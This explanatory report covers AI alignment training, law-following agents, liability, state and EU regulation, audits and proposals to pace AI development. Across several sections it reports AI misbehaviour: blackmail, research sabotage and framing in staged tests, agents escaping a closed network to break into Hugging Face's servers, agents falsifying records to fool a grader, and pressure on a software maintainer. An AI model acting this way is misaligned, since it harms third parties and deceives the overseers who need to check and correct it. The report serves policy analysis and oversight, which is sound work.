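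Some AI developers write down the principles their models should follow. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a Model Spec, both written in ordinary language. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority so that users cannot override the company's most basic rules. In one common training method, an AI model compares possible answers against the written principles, and training makes the better answers more likely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out that a model has to understand notions such as "harmless" before written principles can guide it, and that it learns them from human text. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could learn human values.

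Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked AI models to judge whether answers broke particular rules. All the models tested became less consistent as the rulebook grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. In one answer, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given the whole Model Spec, which contains the same rule. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

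These experiments tested models as judges, and an agent might be better or worse at following rules than at judging compliance. But a company that checked its agents against a whole rulebook at once would miss violations it would catch by checking one rule at a time. Liao and colleagues also suspect that current training adds to the problem, because developers usually reward a model for following one rule at a time rather than for satisfying all of them together.

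### Which training carried over to new situations?

Anthropic used its staged blackmail scenarios to test whether training can improve a model's conduct in situations the training did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed the misbehaviour to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chat without tools. They concluded that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from internet text. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had improved only the character with that name.

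They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three staged tests, in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training material | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in scenarios like the tests | 30 | 15% |
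| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in scenarios much like the tests, made little difference until the examples also included the reasons for it. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of scenarios and used about one twenty-eighth as much material, even though the dilemma was always the user's. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal, and misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

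Training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, but training on the advice conversations did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never used blackmail. In unfamiliar situations, though, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had the newer kind of training. A developer that trains on its own test can therefore stop the test from revealing misbehaviour without fixing the underlying problem.

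Documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories was written to address blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Seven months later, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

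The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found some training that carried over and some that didn't, and measured the difference mainly on a few staged scenarios. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encouraged that. This is a serious gap, because the July 2026 incidents look much more like reward gaming than blackmail. Anthropic had used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably received this kind of training before it made up people in order to pressure a real software maintainer.

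Other evidence is more encouraging about failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

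Developers also need to know whether good test results predict good behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Tests can therefore help a developer choose the safer of two models even when they misestimate how often either will misbehave.

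### Agents with legal duties

Private companies write these constitutions and can change them whenever they like. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose adding a limit that companies do not control. An agent would stay loyal to its user but refuse to break the law for them. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", and worry most about henchmen in government. A minister who wants to wiretap a political rival illegally has to find civil servants willing to do it, but an AI henchman would comply.

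One argument for using law rather than ethics as the added limit on AI systems is that legislatures make laws in public and courts settle disputes about what those laws mean. When Google's Gemini image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, critics accused the company of building its employees' politics into the product, and there was no court of ethics to decide who was right.

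Older proposals for making AI systems follow the law assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Today's models can read statutes and court decisions directly, look up changes to them, and could ask a lawyer about hard cases.

The proposal needs a new legal category. O'Keefe and colleagues would make an agent a *legal actor*, which has duties and can violate them but need not have rights. A *legal person*, such as an adult or a company, has both rights and duties. The law already separates the two when it protects small children and dead bodies while expecting little or nothing of them. Critics reply that an agent is a tool, and that we blame the person who stabs someone, not the knife. But if a knife could detect that somebody was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

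Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spain, which recognises entities without legal personality. Spanish tax law, for example, can treat an estate that no heir has yet accepted as a taxpayer. Unlike the estate, an AI agent usually has no assets from which to pay.

Penalties cannot deter an AI agent that has no money or liberty to lose, so the law has to be enforced against people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that duties could fall on those who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. A developer might have to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law, and anyone who deployed an agent that broke the law might have to pay for the harm regardless of fault. Requirements that apply in advance suit developers better than ordinary users, because developers are few and can afford to comply. Drivers already face both advance requirements and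 liability, since they need a licence before they drive and are liable for accidents afterwards.

Advance checks matter most in government because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments give AI agents any public power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

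Many offences also depend on what the offender knew or intended. Courts infer a person's intentions from outward evidence, and O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could do the same for an AI agent, using its instructions, its training and its written reasoning. If an agent wrote that an action would give it access to somebody else's server, and then took that action, a court could treat the access as intended. Written reasoning may become scarcer, however. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

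Legislators could avoid the question of intent by defining separate offences for AI agents. An agent might then commit fraud if it made a false statement to obtain property and a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the statement to cause harm.

### Unclear laws and unjust laws

Suppose a shop asks an agent to copy a competitor's prices from a website whose terms forbid automated copying. Lawyers have argued for years about when this is illegal. A human employee might ask the company's lawyer and wait, but a widely used agent could face the same question in thousands of shops before any court answered it. An agent that refused every doubtful request would be of little use, but accepting them all would make the legal limit nearly meaningless. Laws also conflict across borders, for example when a court in one country demands data that another country forbids the company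 to hand over. The inconsistency that Liao and colleagues found makes these problems harder, because a national legal code contains far more rules than the Model Spec.

An agent could be made to follow only some laws. In a discussion below *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online version of the idea, its author explained that the proposal covered only a defined set of rules. A commenter objected that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea in all circumstances. That objection fails when the user is the criminal, since an agent that follows an extortionist's preferences will help with the extortion. The later article focuses on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, where the basic prohibitions are fairly clear.

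Unjust laws are a harder problem. Where the law forbids people to shelter dissidents, a strictly law-following agent would refuse to help hide them. It could also refuse to help the police find them, at least where no law compelled it to help. The argument from legitimacy does not cover this case, because O'Keefe and colleagues make it for republics with elected legislatures and independent courts. They do not want law to be the only limit on an agent, and they expect that even law-following agents will occasionally have to break the law. How strictly agents should obey is unresolved. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI did not try to state a consensus in its *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

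The most immediate difficulty is technical. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training gives no strong guarantee that an agent will comply with its legal duties. Hernandez Delgado thinks agents can coherently have such duties without being legal persons, but warns that they might obey the law only when they expect to be checked. For now, the proposal is better understood as a standard for judging developers than as a way of controlling agents.

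### Who pays for a break-in that nobody intended?

Suppose a developer gives an agent a hacking puzzle on a network that is supposed to be closed. The agent gets out, finds a password on the public internet, and uses it to search a small web-hosting company's servers for the answer. The company spends $1 million investigating the break-in and rebuilding its servers, and one customer loses the only copies of her family photographs. Nobody at the developer told the agent to leave the network or knew that it had.

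A criminal case would probably fail. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and no person did. Prosecutors cannot charge the agent, because it is not a legal person. They can charge a company, but usually only if an employee had the necessary state of mind. They would have a much stronger case if the developer's staff had noticed the break-in on Monday and let the agent continue until Wednesday.

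The hosting company could instead sue for negligence, which requires it to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is part of reasonable care if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

If a monitoring system costs $20,000 per test and cuts the chance of a $1 million break-in from 10 to 2 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of $80,000, so a developer that left it off would be negligent. In a claim over the attack on Hugging Face, a lawyer would surely point out that OpenAI had a suitable monitoring system but had not switched it on for those tests.

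The hosting company would still face two obstacles. The developer holds the evidence, and courts in many places restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, meaning those without injury or physical damage. It is uncertain whether courts would count servers as damaged if they work perfectly but can't be trusted.

An article in the National Law Review suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which requires brokers to name the people who supervise their automated trading systems. A company with a highly autonomous agent would name a senior person who could pause it and record when staff must review its activity. In a lawsuit, these records would make it easier to show who should have acted and when.

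Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was careful. Some scholars would extend this rule to AI agents. Under it, the hosting company would have a better argument than the developer, because the agent broke in to finish the puzzle it had been given. The developer might answer that an agent stops doing its job when it leaves its assigned network, as employers sometimes argue that an employee who caused an accident on a private errand was not working at the time.

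### Product liability in Europe

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

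A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under the new rules, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

This would not help the hosting company, because only individuals can claim under the directive. The customer could claim if the agent destroyed her photographs, since the directive covers the destruction of private data, but not if it only read them. Her claim would also be in doubt if the agent ran on an unreleased model, as most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, because the developer could argue that it had never put the product on the market or into service. The directive is therefore weakest where developers use their own systems internally, and that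 is where rapid self-improvement would take place.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped businesses too. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a developer's fault caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European hosting company would therefore have to bring a negligence claim under national law, which differs between member states.

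### The case for strict liability

Even a careful developer will sometimes cause harm. With the monitoring system switched on, each test still has a 2 per cent chance of a $1 million break-in, an expected loss of $20,000. Under a negligence rule, outsiders bear that loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careful, as people who use explosives often must. Suppose a test is worth $15,000 more to the developer than it costs to run. A developer liable only for negligence will run the test, but a strictly liable developer will not unless it finds a safer way to run it.

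A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have applied this principle to AI. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, developers of certain models would have been strictly liable for some harms to third parties if the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult of sound mind did the same. Using a stranger's password to search a company's servers would clearly meet that test, so the hosting company would not have to show what the developer did wrong.

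One objection to strict liability is that it would make safety tests more expensive. AISI caused its incident while trying to find out how dangerous models are, and a small institute that faced million-dollar claims might stop running such tests. Legislators could address this by requiring insurance or limiting what public testers have to pay.

Strict liability also cannot deter losses larger than the developer could pay. A company worth $1 billion would lose the same amount whether its agent caused $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases when the same conduct could have led to a disaster too large to compensate. The developer in the example might then owe far more than $1 million if its agent could as easily have entered a hospital's network.

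All of these rules require the victim to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. The developer of an open-weight model might never find out what copies of it did on other people's computers.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. An agent with its own funds could pay a victim without a long dispute over whether the developer, operator or user was at fault. But compulsory insurance could also pay victims without such a dispute, and it wouldn't require making the agent a legal person.

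In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that letting AI systems own property and enforce contracts could make people safer. If a capable system's goals conflict with ours, it has a reason to act against us before we switch it off or retrain it, and we have a reason to switch it off first. With these rights, it could gain from trade and would have something to lose from a conflict. This is the strongest case for personhood that rests on human interests, but it matters mainly once developers have built a system they cannot control. Such a system might also use its property to gain power legally, and rights that protected it from being switched off would remove one of the best remedies for a mistake.

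Personhood could also protect developers from their victims' claims. A developer might assign its riskiest work to an agent that owned $1,000, and the hosting company would recover only that much of its $1 million loss. Limited companies create a similar problem, but a court can at least question their directors.

Courts would also have trouble deciding who the defendant was. If hundreds of copies of one model joined in an attack, as at Hugging Face, a court could treat each copy, all the copies together, or the stored model they came from as a legal person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons.

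None of these objections addresses the possibility that some AI systems have interests of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether they do, but note that the troubling precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They also wonder whether society could indefinitely withhold rights from agents that had become important to the economy. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has proposed designing AI systems so that nobody would have grounds to claim rights for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, objects that this would make the systems less capable and less aligned, and would set them against people.

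If some AI systems turned out to have interests, that would be a reason to protect them from cruelty but not to release their developers from liability, since the hosting company would still need a defendant that could pay $1 million.

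## Who checks what happens inside AI companies?

People can sue over an AI system's conduct only after it has harmed them, and only if they find out whose system it was. Regulators could look for problems earlier, but most AI rules start to apply when a company offers a model to customers. Companies use the systems that matter most for self-improvement internally before that point. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

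### Out of public view

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) use the term *internal deployment* for a working AI system that only its developer's organisation can use. They argue that such systems can carry more risk than public ones. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

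When a public model misbehaves, users complain and outside researchers investigate, so regulators hear about it even if the company says nothing. Internal systems don't get this outside scrutiny. Regulators need to know how powerful an internal system is and what it does before they can tell whether a law covers it, but they often have no right to that information until they have shown that the law applies.

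The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). But the department would have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant systems applies only to those made available outside the company. A company could use a very capable system internally for years without anyone enforcing the law against it.

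### Rules in three states and the European Union

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws follow it closely, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Union's AI Act is broader, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with it.

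| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model has a connection to New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
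| What they must publish | A safety framework and a report on each model they release | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | A summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Audits | None required | None required | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
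| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The penalties differ more than the duties. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue risks at most $3 million for a repeated violation in New York, but up to $300 million in the European Union. New York originally set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect.

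New York has prepared to enforce its law more thoroughly than the size of its fines suggests. DIGIT, a new office inside the state's financial regulator, will oversee developers and charge them for the cost. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

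The state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations could quickly become outdated. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 next year. The laws would then not count it as a frontier model, although it would be just as dangerous. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change it.

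### How far do they reach inside?

All three state laws mention internal use. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, and every three months it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of those risks. It must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines that word, so a company could run a model for months before deciding that its use had become extensive. The public reports cover only models that outsiders can use.

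The European rules may cover internal systems too. The AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think that the Act's exemption for scientific research would not cover AI that speeds up commercial model development. No regulator or court has tested this reading. Even if it is right, the code requires detailed safety reports only for models that reach the market. For models used only internally, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

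Another weakness is that assessments can go out of date. If a company assesses a research system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to more tools, by March the system may be able to do far more than it could when it was assessed. Under the European code the developer judges whether its safety case still holds, and under the American laws it sets its own criteria for a substantial change, so a long series of small changes might never trigger a new assessment.

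Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would find that hard to check from outside. A limit on the total computing power used to run a system would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

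Only California's law was in force in July 2026, and it requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds. Two involve death or bodily injury, from stolen model weights or from loss of control. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused none of these harms, although the law names a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the dangers.

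The fourth kind, which is closer to what happened, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their conduct, but apparently to fool the grader, and OpenAI could argue that this did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. A cautious company would probably have reported the attack, but one that preferred not to would have had a defensible reason.

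If the attack did count as an incident, the deadline for reporting it would have depended on the state. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its own security alert to the break-in. California would have required a report by 4 August, and New York and Illinois would have required one by 23 July if their laws had been in force. But their definitions of an incident are nearly the same as California's, so the shorter deadline would not have helped if the attack fell outside the definition.

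The European code fits the case better, because it calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even when the model involved is never released. Its five-day deadline for reporting such a breach would have fallen on 25 July. It is less clear whether European rules apply to a research model used only inside an American company. They would apply more clearly to the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

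All of these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a developer that monitors its systems poorly has less to report. None of the state laws would have required Anthropic to report something as minor as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Even if one had, the two months before Anthropic discovered the tip would not have counted toward the deadline.

New York's law reduces this problem a little. As the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it cannot wait until it finishes investigating. DIGIT can also add reporting requirements, and could require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, whatever the damage. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack whether or not it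 counted as catastrophic.

Employees may notice dangers that regulators cannot see. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish staff who report catastrophic dangers, and require large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who sees something alarming while training a model would have to rely on more general whistleblower law. New York's act has no such protections.

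### Promises to the White House

The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

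- technical controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them

Unlike most of the state rules, the accord covers training as well as release, so it applies directly to internal systems. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

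The companies agreed that by 31 December each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

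The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six companies could each hire an auditor who looks for different things, and all could pass. The accord's advantage over Illinois's law is that it brings in outside auditors a year earlier.

### Is early access a licence?

In June 2026 Trump also ordered a system for examining frontier models before their public release. Under this system, the government asks developers for access up to 30 days in advance. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the system as voluntary and as a response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

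Events that month made compliance look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw a product will treat a request as a condition of release, even if the order calls it voluntary.

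The administration's answer to its critics is that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. That is legally correct, since a developer can release a model without applying to anyone. In practice, the critics have the better argument, because developers now have a strong reason to seek approval but lack the protections that usually come with a licence. A licensing law would normally set out what an applicant has to show, how long the government may take and where to appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

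A check before release also comes too late for internal systems. If a developer used a model for research for four months and then gave the government 30 days' access, the model would have worked for at least three months, and could have helped build its successor, before any official saw it.

### What should companies measure?

Regulators can request few standard figures that show how much AI research is done by AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Some, such as the number of human researchers and the share of the budget spent on computing power instead of staff, track how much of the research AI does. Others track how much control people have over the research. These include how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert the company's rules, and what permissions those systems have.

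The control indicators are meant to reveal what they call the *oversight gap*:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose that AI systems make 1,000 important changes to a company's code each week and staff can properly check 800, leaving 200 that are not properly checked. A year later, better tools let the same staff check 2,000 changes a week, but the systems now make 5,000, leaving 3,000. If the company reported only how many changes its staff had checked, its oversight would seem to be improving.

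No single indicator is enough, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading them together. If a company uses AI for more of its high-stakes decisions and also finds more defects in AI-generated research, that is more worrying than either change alone. They suggest companies start with figures that are easy to collect, such as headcount and how they divide their computing power. Rechecking past work to count the errors reviewers missed would be more informative, but takes the most effort.

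Better figures could also help settle whether self-improvement will accelerate. Chan and colleagues explain that estimating the return to research effort, r, requires data on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports. Anyone who wanted to limit the speed of development would need the same data.

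The figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies poorly in such a small industry. If there were three developers, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the combined figure for the other two. Confidential reports to a regulator are safer, but they require the public to trust the regulator.

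### Who audits the figures?

Companies can choose definitions that make them look good, or make mistakes. METR could correct Anthropic's August risk report only because it had seen private data. Neither California nor New York provides a way to verify the summaries companies submit.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report. But the audit tests whether a company has met the law's framework requirements, and each company sets its own risk thresholds within that framework, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. Developers also send the state the redacted version of the report, so officials could face the same difficulty as readers of METR's heavily redacted assessment.

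In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors secure access to non-public information so they can check both a company's safety claims and its practices. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Of the four levels, only continuous checks suit systems that change every week.

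Auditors who depend on their clients for income can lose their independence. Arthur Andersen, which approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron, earned more in 2000 from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Illinois's rules should prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but developers there still choose and pay their auditors. A state could reduce the remaining pressure on auditors by assigning them to developers and paying them from a fee on all developers, much as New York already pays for DIGIT.

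There are also few people qualified to do this work, and many of them could earn far more at the companies they would be auditing. METR took eleven weeks to assess one company. At that rate, a team could complete fewer than five assessments a year, too few to cover all six of the accord's signatories annually.

### Examiners inside the building

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider stationing independent auditors or supervisors inside certain AI companies, and compare this with the supervision of nuclear plants and banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power station, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has had examiners working inside the largest national banks.

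A resident examiner could notice things that no report would mention. At OpenAI in May 2026, an examiner with access to the logs could have asked why agents in training were using an unauthorised message board. In July, the examiner could have asked whether the monitoring system was switched on before the hacking tests began. The examiner could have asked both questions without understanding the model better than its developers did.

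Regulators can miss serious risks even when their examiners work inside a company. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades made by its London office, although the US Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at the bank. The examiners relied on information from the bank, which had not told them enough about the trades. AI companies would be even harder to supervise, because their own staff do not fully understand the systems they build.

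Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to see things its way, or hope to work there. The nuclear commission limits this by moving its resident inspectors after at most seven years. An AI regulator would probably have to move its examiners sooner and restrict the jobs they could take afterwards, which would make them harder to recruit.

Protecting companies' secrets is a more serious problem than cost. Ten examiners at each of six companies would be only 60 people, and employing them would cost very little compared with what these companies spend on chips. But an examiner would learn which methods improved a company's models, and a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would pay a great deal for that information. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, drugs and nuclear power already handle valuable secrets. An AI regulator could limit the damage from leaks by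 letting examiners read sensitive material only on the company's own computers.

Governments could misuse these powers too. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let a government slow every company except one it favoured. This worry is more than theoretical, because in June 2026 officials removed two models from the market without a published standard for judging the decision. A safer design would give examiners wide access but no power to halt an AI system, and would require a government that wanted to halt one to give its reasons to a court.

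That would not remove the danger completely, because an official planning a coup would still find it useful to know which company had the most capable unreleased system and how well it was guarded. Examiners should therefore report to more than one body, including some that the head of government does not control.

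## Could AI development be slowed or capped?

*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work and institutions can keep up. An examiner inside an AI company may discover that research is moving too fast for anyone to check, but discovering this doesn't slow it down. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have adopted or proposed three designs that could pace AI development, and OpenAI has proposed a fourth.

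| Design | Measure | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that triggers safeguards (Anthropic's safety policy) | How much AI speeds up the company's progress | The company | Nothing has to end, because work continues with the safeguards in place |
| Cap on growth per period (Amodei's waiting period) | Gain in capability per month, or the time before a new model may work on its successors | Congress, with an agency able to extend the wait | The end of each period, when the next one begins |
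| Ceiling that rises (OpenAI's evolving limits) | How capable the models are and how good the safeguards are | The companies, by agreement | Evidence of adequate safeguards, which raises the ceiling |
| Full pause (Anthropic's June conditions) | Whether frontier development has stopped | Several companies in several countries | Conditions set in advance |

Only the pause stops progress altogether. Under the other designs companies keep improving their models, though sometimes much more slowly.

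### Amodei's essay and its reception

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that in late July Sam Altman of OpenAI said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development.

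On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the industry must slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

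He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling capable ones. Researchers can learn this from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

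Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also praised the essay and linked it to his own proposal for a body that would test frontier models before release, according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

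The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were hostile to the proposal. Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The first step has gone better than the others, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

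### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's progress, whether Anthropic has observed the speed-up or only expects it. After reading METR's assessment of the company, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

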